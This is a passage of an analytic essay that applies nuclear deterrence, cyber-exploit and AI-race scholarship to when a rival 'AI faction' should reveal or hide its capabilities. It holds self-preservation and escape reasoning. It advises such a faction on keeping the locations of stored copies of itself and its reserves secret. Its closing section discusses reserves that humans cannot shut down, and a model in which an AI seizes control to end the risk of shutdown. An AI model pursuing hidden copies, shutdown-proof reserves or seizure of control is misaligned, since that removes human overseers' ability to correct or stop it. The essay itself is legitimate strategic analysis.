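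### Why exposure did not lead to an attack

The submarine case seems to count against the rule. When the Soviet Union learned that its enemy could find part of its nuclear force, it built better submarines and moved them. In terms of Schelling's game, the news raised the Soviet estimate of the chance that an American surprise attack would succeed, and the countermeasures lowered that chance again. They also made Soviet submarines harder to find, which Schelling had thought Americans should perhaps want.

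But the tracking threatened only one part of the Soviet arsenal. During the 1960s the Soviet Union had built more land-based missiles, put them in hardened silos, and cut the time needed to launch them in a crisis from several hours to minutes. Losing the submarines would not have left it defenceless, so it could spend years on a remedy. A faction that kept its entire means of retaliation in a few data centres within its rival's reach would have less reason to be patient.

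Countermeasures can also be dangerous. A missile that can launch from its silo within minutes is harder to destroy, but its owner has less time to find out whether a warning is false. A quieter submarine makes a surprise attack less attractive without making an accident more likely.

Some strategists would provoke countermeasures on purpose. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, argues that concealing a capability delays a rival's response, while revealing it can provoke one that the owner wants. He suggests that the United States might demonstrate that it can threaten a competitor's nuclear forces and their command systems. The competitor might then spend more on protecting them and less on conventional forces. This suggestion is nearly the opposite of the rule. In 1984, Navy Secretary John Lehman similarly told Congress that American pressure would force the Soviets to use their attack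 submarines to guard their missile submarines.

Mahnken would have a government consider five things before revealing a capability:

- how much the rival thinks the capability affects the military balance;
- how the rival's bureaucracy is likely to react;
- how quickly the rival could counter it;
- how much effort that would take;
- how easily the government could move on to the next step in the competition.

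The last of these adds to Green and Long's two variables, because an owner loses little by revealing a capability it is about to surpass. But the nuclear suggestion depends on the rival choosing to spend money. A frightened rival could instead set its existing weapons to launch more quickly, which is cheaper. Mahnken offers the idea as an illustration and wants a way to assess the risks of any disclosure, including the rival's possible responses.

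### Existence, amount, location and mechanism

Retaliatory forces need secrets too. A missile submarine can deter only if the enemy knows about it, and it can survive only if the enemy doesn't know where it is. A faction therefore has to decide separately about four kinds of information:

- *existence*: that it has the capability at all;
- *amount*: how much of it there is;
- *location*: where it is now;
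- *mechanism*: how it works, including what would defeat it.

A government can announce that it has missile submarines and say how many missiles they carry, but it has to hide their positions. According to Stefanick (2025), American missile submarines are secure largely because even the first steps of a search for them are impractical. They can reach tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean.

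A country with missile submarines also needs to know whether an enemy could find them. In fiscal year 1970 the United States began a research programme on the security of its own missile submarines. According to an account from the Naval Submarine League, the organisations running it were chosen partly because they had never worked on antisubmarine research, since the Pentagon wanted a fresh look at the problem.

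A rival that learns how a capability works may be able to work out where it is. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* gives the example of the Soviet SS-25, a road-mobile nuclear missile. The missile and its launch vehicle together weighed more than 100 tons, so they could use only certain roads, and they travelled with a command post, a fuel tanker and at least one security vehicle. If the crew radioed that they had reached "Location XYZ", an eavesdropper could not locate them from the name alone. But someone who had watched the force for long enough could match the name to a particular launch site. Even an old position can therefore be worth hiding if it would help a rival learn the force's patterns.

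An AI faction could do the same with stored copies of its software. It might tell a rival that the copies exist and roughly how many there are, but not where they are or how they would restart.

Holmes objects that Green and Long use the word "capability" for hardware, when it properly means the ability to do something. In his sense, a navy could reveal a capability by showing that it can hit ships accurately at a certain distance, while keeping the missile's technical details secret. It is hard to judge how much a rival can work out from the effect, though cryptographic proofs might help with this for some digital capabilities.

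### What secrecy costs the owner

Holmes also argues that secrecy can weaken a weapon, because crews who have never used it under realistic conditions are likely to use it badly, and it may not work at all. Green and Long describe how secrecy also hampers planning. Even in classified wargames, many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes, so they have to assume that some unexplained capability exists and will work. One American wargamer called this "magic pixie dust". An AI faction that hid a capability from most of its members would face the same problem, but a single agent might not.

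The capabilities that impress a rival may also differ from those that work. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet and American warships. The Soviet ships looked more powerful because their decks were crowded with missiles and antennae, but the American ships stored better missiles out of sight. Holmes also borrows Henry Kissinger's description of deterrence as the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both, which means there is no deterrence if any of the three is zero.

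Besides developing a countermeasure, a rival may copy a capability it learns about, and so may other countries that are watching. David Allison and Stephen Herzog discussed the risks of such technological diffusion in a 2020 *Correspondence* with Green and Long. If an AI faction published an attack method, every other faction able to run it could use it too.

### Revealing a capability during a crisis

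Green and Long's theory concerns peacetime competition. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, 2024), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses a formal model to examine when a state should reveal a secret capability in a crisis, and identifies three situations in which doing so could make sense.

A state that is much stronger than its rival realises can reveal a weapon instead of moving forces or fighting. If the two sides are about equal and the rival is gambling, revealing the weapon may make the rival see the risk and reconsider. A state can also reveal new technology to compensate for performing poorly in another war. Because of Russia's difficulties in Ukraine, Jensen and colleagues expected it to show off more new weapons than the United States.

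All three depend on correcting a rival's underestimate of the other side's strength, an error that Fearon lists among the causes of war. The rival's intelligence services have to notice the disclosure and interpret it as intended, so the study recommends combining it with diplomacy. It also warns that revealing a capability can trigger escalation or give the rival time to develop a countermeasure.

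But the three situations do not distinguish retaliatory capabilities from disarming ones, and that difference matters more in a crisis. A rival that learns in peacetime that its forces are vulnerable can spend years making them safer, as the Soviet Union did. In a crisis it may have only days, so the disclosed capability is more likely to keep working. That makes the capability more useful as a threat, but the rival also has fewer ways to protect its forces without using them.

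## Does revealing a disarming capability provoke an attack, and is hiding it safer?

According to the second half of the rule, a rival will be tempted to strike first if it learns that somebody can disarm it. The Soviet Union did not strike when it learned that the Americans were trailing its submarines, but it had other nuclear forces and years to respond. An AI faction's rival might have no other forces and much less time.

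A rival R that learns that faction A can disarm it has at least five options:

- It can pre-empt.
- It can launch a preventive attack.
- It can make concessions.
- It can repair the weakness or move its forces out of reach.
- It can make its forces quicker to fire, for instance by letting local commanders launch them or by automating the launch.

A weapon that already works is more likely to lead to pre-emption, because R has to consider whether A is about to use it. A project that will work next year gives R a motive for preventive attack, even if R is sure of its own safety today.

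If A hides the capability, R has no reason to do any of these things until R becomes suspicious. But R also keeps bargaining as though its forces worked.

### How a hidden advantage can lead to war

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) compares how much effectiveness nuclear weapons and digital attacks lose when an enemy finds out about them. Nuclear weapons lose little, because an enemy that knows all about a country's missiles still can't stop every one, and a single missile could destroy the enemy's capital. The Soviet Union kept most military matters secret, but it paraded its missiles through Red Square and let satellites watch its missile and submarine bases. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness helped keep the peace, because the Soviet and American governments could both see that a war would ruin them.

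A digital attack can lose almost all its value once it is revealed, because the target can then fix the weakness it exploits. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but its targets could patch their systems within weeks of its discovery. An attacker therefore struggles to prove it has such a weapon without making the weapon useless, which is known as the cyber commitment problem. For this reason, Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that digital attacks are better for "winning" than for "warning". They allow for exceptions, such as an implant buried so deep in the target's hardware that nobody can remove it in time.

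The two kinds of weapon become dangerous together when one side secretly breaks into the other's nuclear command network, which includes the warning sensors, the command posts and the links to the weapons. Suppose A has done this to R, and R can no longer launch. In a crisis, A sees no need to back down. R doesn't know that its deterrent has failed, so it expects that standing firm will make A give way. Each side then escalates, which is reasonable given what it knows.

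The bargaining model from the first section shows why A might not tell R about its break-in. In this hypothetical example, war destroys a fifth of the disputed resources, and A's break-in raises its chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent.

- If A keeps the secret, it expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war and will accept nothing less. R still thinks the odds are even and holds out for 0.4. The demands add up to 1.12, so they cannot reach a deal.
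- If A reveals the break-in and R can't repair the damage, R expects only 0.08 from war. Both sides then prefer any deal that gives A between 0.72 and 0.92.
- If A reveals it and R repairs the damage, the odds are even again, and A can expect a deal worth between 0.4 and 0.6.

The last outcome is worse for A than going to war without disclosing the capability. If deals settle in the middle of the range, A gains from disclosure only when the chance of repair is below about 31 per cent.

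A nuclear war would destroy far more than a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over. If both expect to lose at least half of it, a deal is always possible in the model, however much they disagree about who would win. The hidden break-in matters because A no longer expects to suffer that destruction, while R assumes that both would.

Gartzke and Lindsay describe how a crisis might develop, depending on whether the break-in is real and what the target notices. A false alarm or a trick can also make the target believe it has detected a break-in that never happened.

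| | Real break-in | No break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Target notices nothing | War becomes more likely | Deterrence holds |
| Target notices but can't repair it | Coercion, or pressure to fire before losing the weapons | Successful bluff, or the same pressure to fire |
| Target notices and repairs it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

They consider the top left case the most dangerous, and in that case A has hidden its advantage perfectly. This is a serious objection to the rule.

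Gartzke and Lindsay also concede that disclosure may help. Much of the earlier work on this danger focused on a target that fires early because it fears losing its weapons. They think the target might instead learn that it is weaker than it believed, and compromise. But the leverage would be brief, and the target could back out of the agreement once it had repaired its network. Partial knowledge could also be worse than none, if the target rushes to use weapons without realising that it has already lost them.

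A has its own reason to hurry, because R may find the break-in at any time and a blinded command network would eventually recover. Gartzke and Lindsay think plans like CANOPY WING made sense only as preparation for a massive strike, since the attacker would have only one chance to use them. An exploit that may not last therefore resembles Schelling's exposed weapon, which its owner must use early or lose.

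The argument is theoretical, and no known nuclear crisis has tested it. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the danger to be greatest between unequal opponents, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger country is more likely to succeed in a break-in, and the weaker one relies on its willingness to risk nuclear war. Two AI factions with equally good defences would be safer, unless one suddenly became much more capable than the other.

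### What players did with a secret exploit

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power called Our State. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour, Other State, stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and declared the region its own. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

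The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: an exploit against Other State's nuclear command network, a vulnerability in its own network, both, or neither. The exploit would probably work and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The briefing described the vulnerability in almost the same words, as an exploit that Other State held against Our State.

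| | Exploit only | Both | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45% | about half that | – | – |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert, and the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

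Across the four conditions, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign in their plans for the second scenario. Twenty planned to use only the digital attack against Other State's nuclear forces, and another 19 combined it with other means, such as air strikes. The remaining four planned a campaign without it, and none of them had received an exploit. Teams that had an exploit but no vulnerability were more likely to choose air or naval strikes on Other State's nuclear forces.

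The players trusted the exploit more than its description justified. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Many players thought a digital attack was less likely to escalate the conflict because it was covert. Yet many teams with a vulnerability planned to fix it, although the briefing said nobody knew how.

The vulnerability-only teams matter most for the rule, because they were in the position of a rival that has just learned that an enemy can disarm it. None of them fired first, so in this game learning of a rival's disarming capability did not lead to pre-emption. In the first scenario, 60 per cent of their players said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so in the second. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

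It did lead some teams to loosen their control over the weapons. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability let lower-level commanders retaliate for a nuclear attack or for a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell Other State about it. Another planned to make its command network autonomous. Schneider and colleagues give examples of such plans but don't report how common they were in each condition.

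The researchers conclude that overconfidence in an exploit was more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability. But the teams had no live opponent to react to their plans, so the game could not produce a spiral of fear. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. Only 9 per cent of the games in the second scenario involved nuclear use, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent comes from a handful of teams.

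The game also did not compare a secret exploit with an announced one, so its results can't separate the effect of hiding a disarming capability from the effect of having it. They suggest that a faction worried about war should consider its own overconfidence as well as its rival's fear. Shared vulnerability was only a weak check on that overconfidence. It roughly halved use of the exploit in the first scenario, but when the stakes rose, nearly every team that had both the exploit and the vulnerability used the exploit.

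### What a frightened rival does to its own forces

The teams that delegated or automated their launch decisions were trading one danger for another. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects governments to make the same trade when they bring AI into their nuclear forces. The more confident a government is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less reason it has to accept risky automation. A government that fears losing a very fast war may delegate its launch authority or adopt *launch on warning*, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any land. Horowitz suggests North Korea, or even Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation than the United States.

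The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Perimeter made destroying the Soviet leadership less useful, but it also made errors more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was malfunctioning and did not report an attack to his superiors, but a fully automated system would have had no officer to make that decision.

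Horowitz says there is too little evidence to test his argument, and that armed forces have good reasons to keep control of their most destructive weapons. If his argument is right, a faction that reveals a disarming capability may not be attacked, but it could spend years facing a rival that has changed its forces in ways that make them more likely to fire by mistake. Hiding the capability avoids this only if the rival does not suspect it, because a rival that fears it has been compromised can make the same changes.

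### Does superiority win concessions?

A faction would have a reason to break the rule if rivals reliably backed down when they learned that they could be disarmed. Scholars of nuclear strategy have long disagreed about whether rivals would. Robert Jervis argued that once both sides can retaliate after any attack, nuclear superiority helps little. In his view, the side that cares more about the dispute and will run more risk tends to win it, and threatening the other side's forces only adds to the danger. Matthew Kroenig argues that superiority does help, because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run more risk. Brendan Green, who co-wrote the studies of submarine tracking, also finds that superiority gave the United States a bargaining advantage late in the Cold War.

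Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the dispute in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Winter-Levy said most academics hold the first view. They think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would not be a victory, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. The second view, called *damage limitation*, has long been American policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and think American threats are more believable if an adversary expects the United States to limit its losses.

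Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 missile launchers, and each attempt is independent. The attacker has only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all, but on average just one will survive. The first camp would point to the 63 per cent chance that at least one launcher survives to retaliate, and the second to the 99 launchers that will probably never fire.

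Neither view supports keeping a disarming capability secret as a bargaining tool. If Kroenig and Green are right, the owner must reveal the advantage to its rival to win concessions, and if Jervis is right, there are few concessions to win. A secret capability is useful only in a war, and having one may make its owner more willing to risk war.

Gartzke and Lindsay point out that the United States showed the Soviet Union that it could sink missile submarines and hit mobile missiles, without giving away the details that would have let the Soviets stop it. They think this gave both governments a clearer view of the balance between them. Revealing a capability while hiding how it works is harder with a software exploit, because a target that knows where to look may find the flaw itself.

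### Sabotaging a rival before it becomes dominant

A rival may be more afraid of an AI project that could produce many disarming weapons than of one such weapon that already exists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that visibly tries to dominate the world through AI should expect other states to sabotage its project. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might locate every nuclear submarine and mobile missile, or make missile defences good enough to stop retaliation.

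They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A threatened state could begin with espionage and then secretly corrupt the rival's training data. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre itself. Their main example is an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence at a desert compound, which satellites could easily see. They argue that China would not wait for the project to succeed.

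Hendrycks and colleagues describe these attacks as both preventive and pre-emptive. By the definitions used here they are preventive, because the attacker fears what the project will make possible later. Their precedents include the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so the examples are better evidence that states are tempted to strike than that they will do so.

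Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tries to estimate how likely MAIM is. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, Delaney divides the argument into three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence (70 per cent likely).
- If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
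- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these together gives a chance of about 25 per cent. The first two give 42 per cent, which is closer to the chance that a bid for dominance provokes an attack. The figures are one person's judgement, but they are useful for locating disagreements. For example, China might fear escalation or believe it can catch up. The United States could also expand its projects in small steps, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

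MAIM also gives a leading state a reason to hide. Delaney notes that if the United States expected China to attack and expected to give in itself, its best strategy might be to avoid racing visibly. China could work this out and might then suspect secret projects even if there were none. Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer inspections that let rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

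Hendrycks and colleagues also want every side to know that the others are ready to carry out sabotage, which means advertising something close to a disarming capability. For attacks on software, this runs into the cyber commitment problem. A missile threat is easier to believe because, they say, nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles. The less destructive forms of sabotage are therefore the hardest to use as a deterrent.

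### If the loser of the race could not retaliate

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also models the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself, and assumes that the loser could not retaliate. "Preemption" in its title means deploying an AGI before the rival does, not attacking the rival.

In the model, two developers compete for a prize *V*. Building the system costs *I*, and it is safe with probability π. If it is not safe, both developers suffer a catastrophic loss *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The winner takes everything, so the expected payoffs are:

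- for deploying first, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*;
- for waiting while the rival deploys, −(1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is. But the developer expects to gain from deploying only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. The "suicide region" is the range between those two values, where each developer deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had.

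Suppose the system is 80 per cent likely to be safe, building it costs 8, and each side would lose 400 in a catastrophe. The suicide region then runs from a prize of 10 to a prize of 110. With a prize of 50, deploying first is worth −48 and letting the rival deploy is worth −80. If each side would lose 800, the region would run from 10 to 210, so the worse disaster would not deter either developer.

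This result depends on each developer believing that the other will deploy anyway. If waiting could persuade the rival to wait too, *D* would no longer cancel. The result also depends on the loser getting nothing. If the loser were sure of a quarter of the prize, the lower limit in the example would double to 20, and if it were sure of half, neither side would gain by going first. The paper therefore recommends agreements to share the winnings. But the winner it describes is too strong for anyone to force it to share, so the loser would have to trust the kind of promise that Fearon thought could fail.

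The model also suggests that the same disclosure can be calming early in a race and alarming near the end. If inspections show that the rival is years from success, the leader has time to slow down and work on safety. If they show that one side has nearly succeeded, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system of its own. That isn't an attack of either kind, but the motive resembles that of a preventive attack, because the side that is behind acts while it still can.

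### The trouble with a strike that nobody can test

Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in the 80,000 Hours interview, doubt that AI would make a disarming strike reliable enough to use. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos at almost the same moment, without having rehearsed it. A single surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. The attacker couldn't safely test its malware on the real command network, because doing so might look like the start of a war. It could practise on a copy, but the copy's accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about a closely guarded system.

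Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's output if it gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The defenders could use netting and decoys to create doubt, even without advanced AI of their own. Winter-Levy adds that even when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union.

If leaders are this cautious, revealing a disarming capability should provoke less fear than the rule assumes, because the rival could expect the capability's owner to distrust it too. The players in the wargame were much less cautious. Most teams with an exploit used it in the second scenario, although they had never tested it. But they had been told that it would probably work, and using it did not commit them to a nuclear attack. An AI faction could run far more simulations than a human staff, but it would still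 have to guess what its rival had hidden.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani take more seriously the possibility that AI will improve faster than rivals can adapt. Some preparations, such as filling the oceans with sensors, would be easy to see and would give rivals time to respond. But rivals might not notice a breakthrough in analysing intelligence that a country already collects. If they didn't, they would have no new reason to attack, but they would also not know to move their submarines or disguise their launchers. In a crisis they would threaten to use forces the other side could already find, which is the situation Gartzke and Lindsay consider most likely to end in war.

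## How would an AI faction sort its capabilities?

Neither showing nor hiding a disarming capability is safe in every case, so a faction would have to judge its capabilities one at a time. It could ask four questions about each:

- Can it reduce the rival's power to retaliate?
- Would it survive the rival's best attack?
- Is it worth more used first than used second?
- Does it still work once the rival knows about it?

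The first three questions match what Schelling wanted from retaliatory forces in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), and the question about knowledge comes from Green and Long.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter also stressed survival in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, where he warned that one outdated bomb could destroy many supersonic jets and ballistic missiles.

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares how badly a country would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and risked an enemy strike. It finds that cutting the number of weapons does little for stability and may even reduce it, because the types of weapon and how a country bases them matter more. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile in its silo. If each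 missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything can target only 50 silos. If each carries three, the attacker can target all 100 with 67 missiles and keep 33 in reserve. A missile with three warheads is therefore worth much more to the side that fires first.

### Combining the answers

For now, any capability that can reduce the rival's power to retaliate counts as disarming, although many digital capabilities also have other uses. Any other capability counts as retaliatory if it would survive an attack and its owner loses nothing by waiting to use it. If it fails either test, the faction should protect it before showing it, because a rival that sees an exposed weapon will expect its owner to use it early.

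| | Still works once known | Fails once known |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliatory | Show openly | Show the effect but not the means |
| Disarming | Give up visibly | Keep secret |

Defences and general cyber skill don't fit in this table, because they can help with both retaliation and disarming.

Here is a constructed inventory for a faction A facing a rival R.

| Capability | Reduces R's retaliation? | Survives attack? | Worth more used first? | Works once known? | Treatment |
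|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve capacity | No | Yes | No | Yes, if its location stays hidden | Show openly |
| Withdrawing services R depends on | No, if R's forces don't use them | Yes, if A keeps control of them | No | Mostly | Show openly |
| Early warning | No | In part | No | Only in part | Show the effect but not the means |
| Locating R's reserves | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if R can't hide them again | Give up visibly |
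| Knowledge of a flaw in R's control systems | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No | Keep secret |

Whether A should reveal its *reserve capacity* depends on whether the reserve would survive a first strike by R. If R could destroy it, revealing it would only give R a target. A should keep the reserve's location secret in either case.

A would have to sort its *services* one by one, according to whether withdrawing each would stop R from retaliating. Cutting off R's payments would hurt R without affecting its weapons, but cutting the power to the machines it would retaliate with would disarm it. A would have to base its threat only on services that R's forces don't use. Once R knew of the threat, it could look for other suppliers, but that would probably take longer than repairing software, and A might see it happening.

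*Early warning* harms nobody, but R may be able to evade the sensors if it learns how they work, so what A should reveal depends on whether the knowledge would help R do that. How R interprets the warning system also depends on the rest of A's arsenal. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* on the blog Isegoria, Schelling describes warning time and survivability as partial substitutes that compete for the same money. If A reveals its warning system but has no secure reserve, R may fear that A will fire on a false alarm.

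The ability to *locate R's reserves* is plainly disarming. Whether A should hide it or give it up depends on whether R could counter it after learning of it. If R could move its reserves beyond A's reach, as the Soviet Union did with its submarines, A would lose the ability by revealing it and so has reason to keep it secret. The table assumes that A could find the reserves again wherever R moved them.

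The *flaw in R's control systems* stops being useful once R repairs it, so A would keep it secret, based on the answer about knowledge. This is the least comfortable of the four choices, because a hidden exploit can make its owner overconfident in a crisis. If A worried about that, it could report the flaw to R, and once R repaired it, A would have given up the capability without having to prove anything about its own systems.

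### Retaliation that works only if secret

If R could block a means of retaliation once R understood how it worked, it may help the AI faction to show the effect but hide the mechanism, depending on how confident R is in its countermeasures.

Suppose R would gain 50 by attacking and lose 100 if A retaliated. R then holds back only if it thinks retaliation is more than 50 per cent likely. While the capability is secret, R might put the chance at 10 per cent. After a demonstration, R might be 90 per cent sure that the capability is real, and would start working on a defence. R still holds back if it thinks its defence has less than about a 44 per cent chance of working.

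A is better off with several unrelated means of retaliation. If R's defence has a 60 per cent chance of working against any one of them, a single means will not deter R, because the chance of retaliation is only 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent. If A has two, either of which could do the full damage, R's chance of blocking both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent, so the chance of retaliation rises to 0.9 × 0.64, or about 58 per cent, which is enough to deter R. A would have to convince R that the second one existed, but might not have to demonstrate it.

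If A has only one such means and R could easily block it, A should not count it as part of its deterrent. A can keep the capability secret in case deterrence fails, but it needs something else to prevent the attack.

### Disarming power that works even when known

A disarming capability that doesn't depend on secrecy may be hard to hide, and assurances alone are unlikely to calm a rival that knows about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) think preventive war between states is particularly plausible if one of them will not, or cannot, credibly commit to not using AGI to dominate its adversaries.

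The United States has partly given up a capability of this sort. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The End of MIRVs for U.S. ICBMs*, it cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each, as the Obama administration had promised in 2010, in order to reduce both sides' incentives to strike first.

But the United States could reverse this. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian deployed warheads, has expired, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that about half of the 400 deployed missiles could carry three warheads each, which would raise the total from 400 warheads to about 800. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Restructure to Bring 'More Capability Faster,' Top Commanders Say* reports that the ability to add warheads remains a requirement. A faction might restore deleted software from a copy far more quickly than anyone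 could refit a missile, so R would have less reason to be reassured by the deletion.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival if it developed AI that gave it a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to secure its preferred outcomes indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may not be technically possible. Adversaries who feared it might still start a preventive war.

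In a simple game, a leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war that would harm both. If the rival waits, the leader gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it, which would benefit only an aggressive leader.

Suppose war would cost each side 30, and an aggressive leader would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage. A leader might try to show restraint by spending money it can't recover. A restrained leader would spend up to 30 to avoid the war, but an aggressive leader would spend up to 130, because it would also keep the chance to gain 100. An aggressive leader can therefore match any payment a restrained leader would make.

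A penalty that the leader faces only if it breaks its promise can work better, because it changes what an aggressive leader wants to do later. In this example the penalty must be at least 100. If it were 60, an aggressive leader could exploit its advantage and still gain 40. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be enough, since a country with overwhelming power might no longer care what others think. They call this the *power shift problem*.

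The *type shift problem* is that a leader may be sincere now and become aggressive later. American declarations about Soviet missile submarines changed in this way between the Carter and Reagan administrations. An AI faction's intentions could change if someone retrained it or new members joined.

Patell and Guest also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to use its advantage against its rivals. For example, the United States could build AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities or reliably refuse to use them. A rival would have to verify these limits in every powerful system it knew about, and verify that there were no others. The limits would also have to cover any new technologies the systems invented and any successors they helped build. These problems seem harder for an AI faction, which might be able to design its own successor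 without human help.

Some of their more speculative ideas would suit a faction better. Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it had little control over, and use them remotely. If it broke its commitments, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An AI faction could likewise run part of its computing in facilities that R could shut off. This resembles Schelling's exchange of hostages, but it conflicts with the advice to keep a survivable reserve, because the more capacity A holds beyond R's reach, the less it would suffer from losing the part in R's hands.

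Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that work only after an enemy attacks, and mechanisms that would disable a country's own assets if it struck first. Both depend on sensors that can't be fooled. The owner might fake an enemy attack to unlock its weapons, or an enemy might fake a first strike by the owner to disable the owner's assets. A limit on where a weapon can operate would be easier to enforce, because the weapon only has to determine its own position.

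The leader has a better chance of preventing an attack if the rival is unsure how much danger it faces. Suppose the rival would lose 200 if the leader exploited its advantage and 30 in a preventive war. It gains by attacking only if it thinks exploitation is more than 15 per cent likely. The rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the leader will get it, and that the leader would use it. If it gives each of these a 60 per cent chance, the combined chance is about 22 per cent, so it attacks. If it instead gives a 40 per cent chance that the leader would use the advantage, the combined chance falls to about 14 per cent and it does not attack. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the leader would get it, the leader would have to bring that last estimate below 15 per cent.

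Trying to reassure a rival can also alarm it. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons programmes could lead rivals to think such weapons are coming, although they think the benefits probably outweigh this risk. Visibly renouncing a capability therefore makes most sense when R already knows about it or will soon discover it. If R suspects nothing, A could dismantle the capability quietly, which wouldn't reassure R but would remove A's temptation to use it.

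### When humans are watching

A faction may intend a disclosure for one rival, but others will often see it. Holmes notes that governments in a long competition try to influence domestic constituents, friends and allies, as well as hostile leaders.

Human governments could react very differently from a rival AI to a surviving reserve. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) describes experts' worry that legal rights for AI would outlaw the off-switch that humans need if a system shows signs of becoming dangerously misaligned or powerful. A reserve that humans couldn't shut down would remove that safeguard whatever the law said. Because shutdown is also a powerful sanction against an AI, the reserve would reduce humans' ability to retaliate. Humans would therefore count it as a disarming capability under the first of the four questions. Because it works even when known, it moves from "show openly"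 to "give up visibly".

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that humans could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent. If so, humans and the AI could each fear that the other would strike first, like Schelling's householder and burglar. The humans' first strike would be to shut the AI down.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI's side of this choice. The AI receives a fixed reward each period until humans shut it down. It can also give up a one-off amount of reward to seize control, which always succeeds in the model and ends the risk of shutdown. Suppose each period's reward is worth 99 per cent as much to the AI as the one before, and humans have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down each period. Cooperation is then worth about 50 periods of reward, and seizing control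 is worth 99 minus the amount given up, so the AI gains by seizing control if it gives up less than about 49.

Saklakov argues that if the AI would lose nothing by seizing control, and both sides know this, there can be no stable peace, because either the AI will attack or humans will shut it down first.

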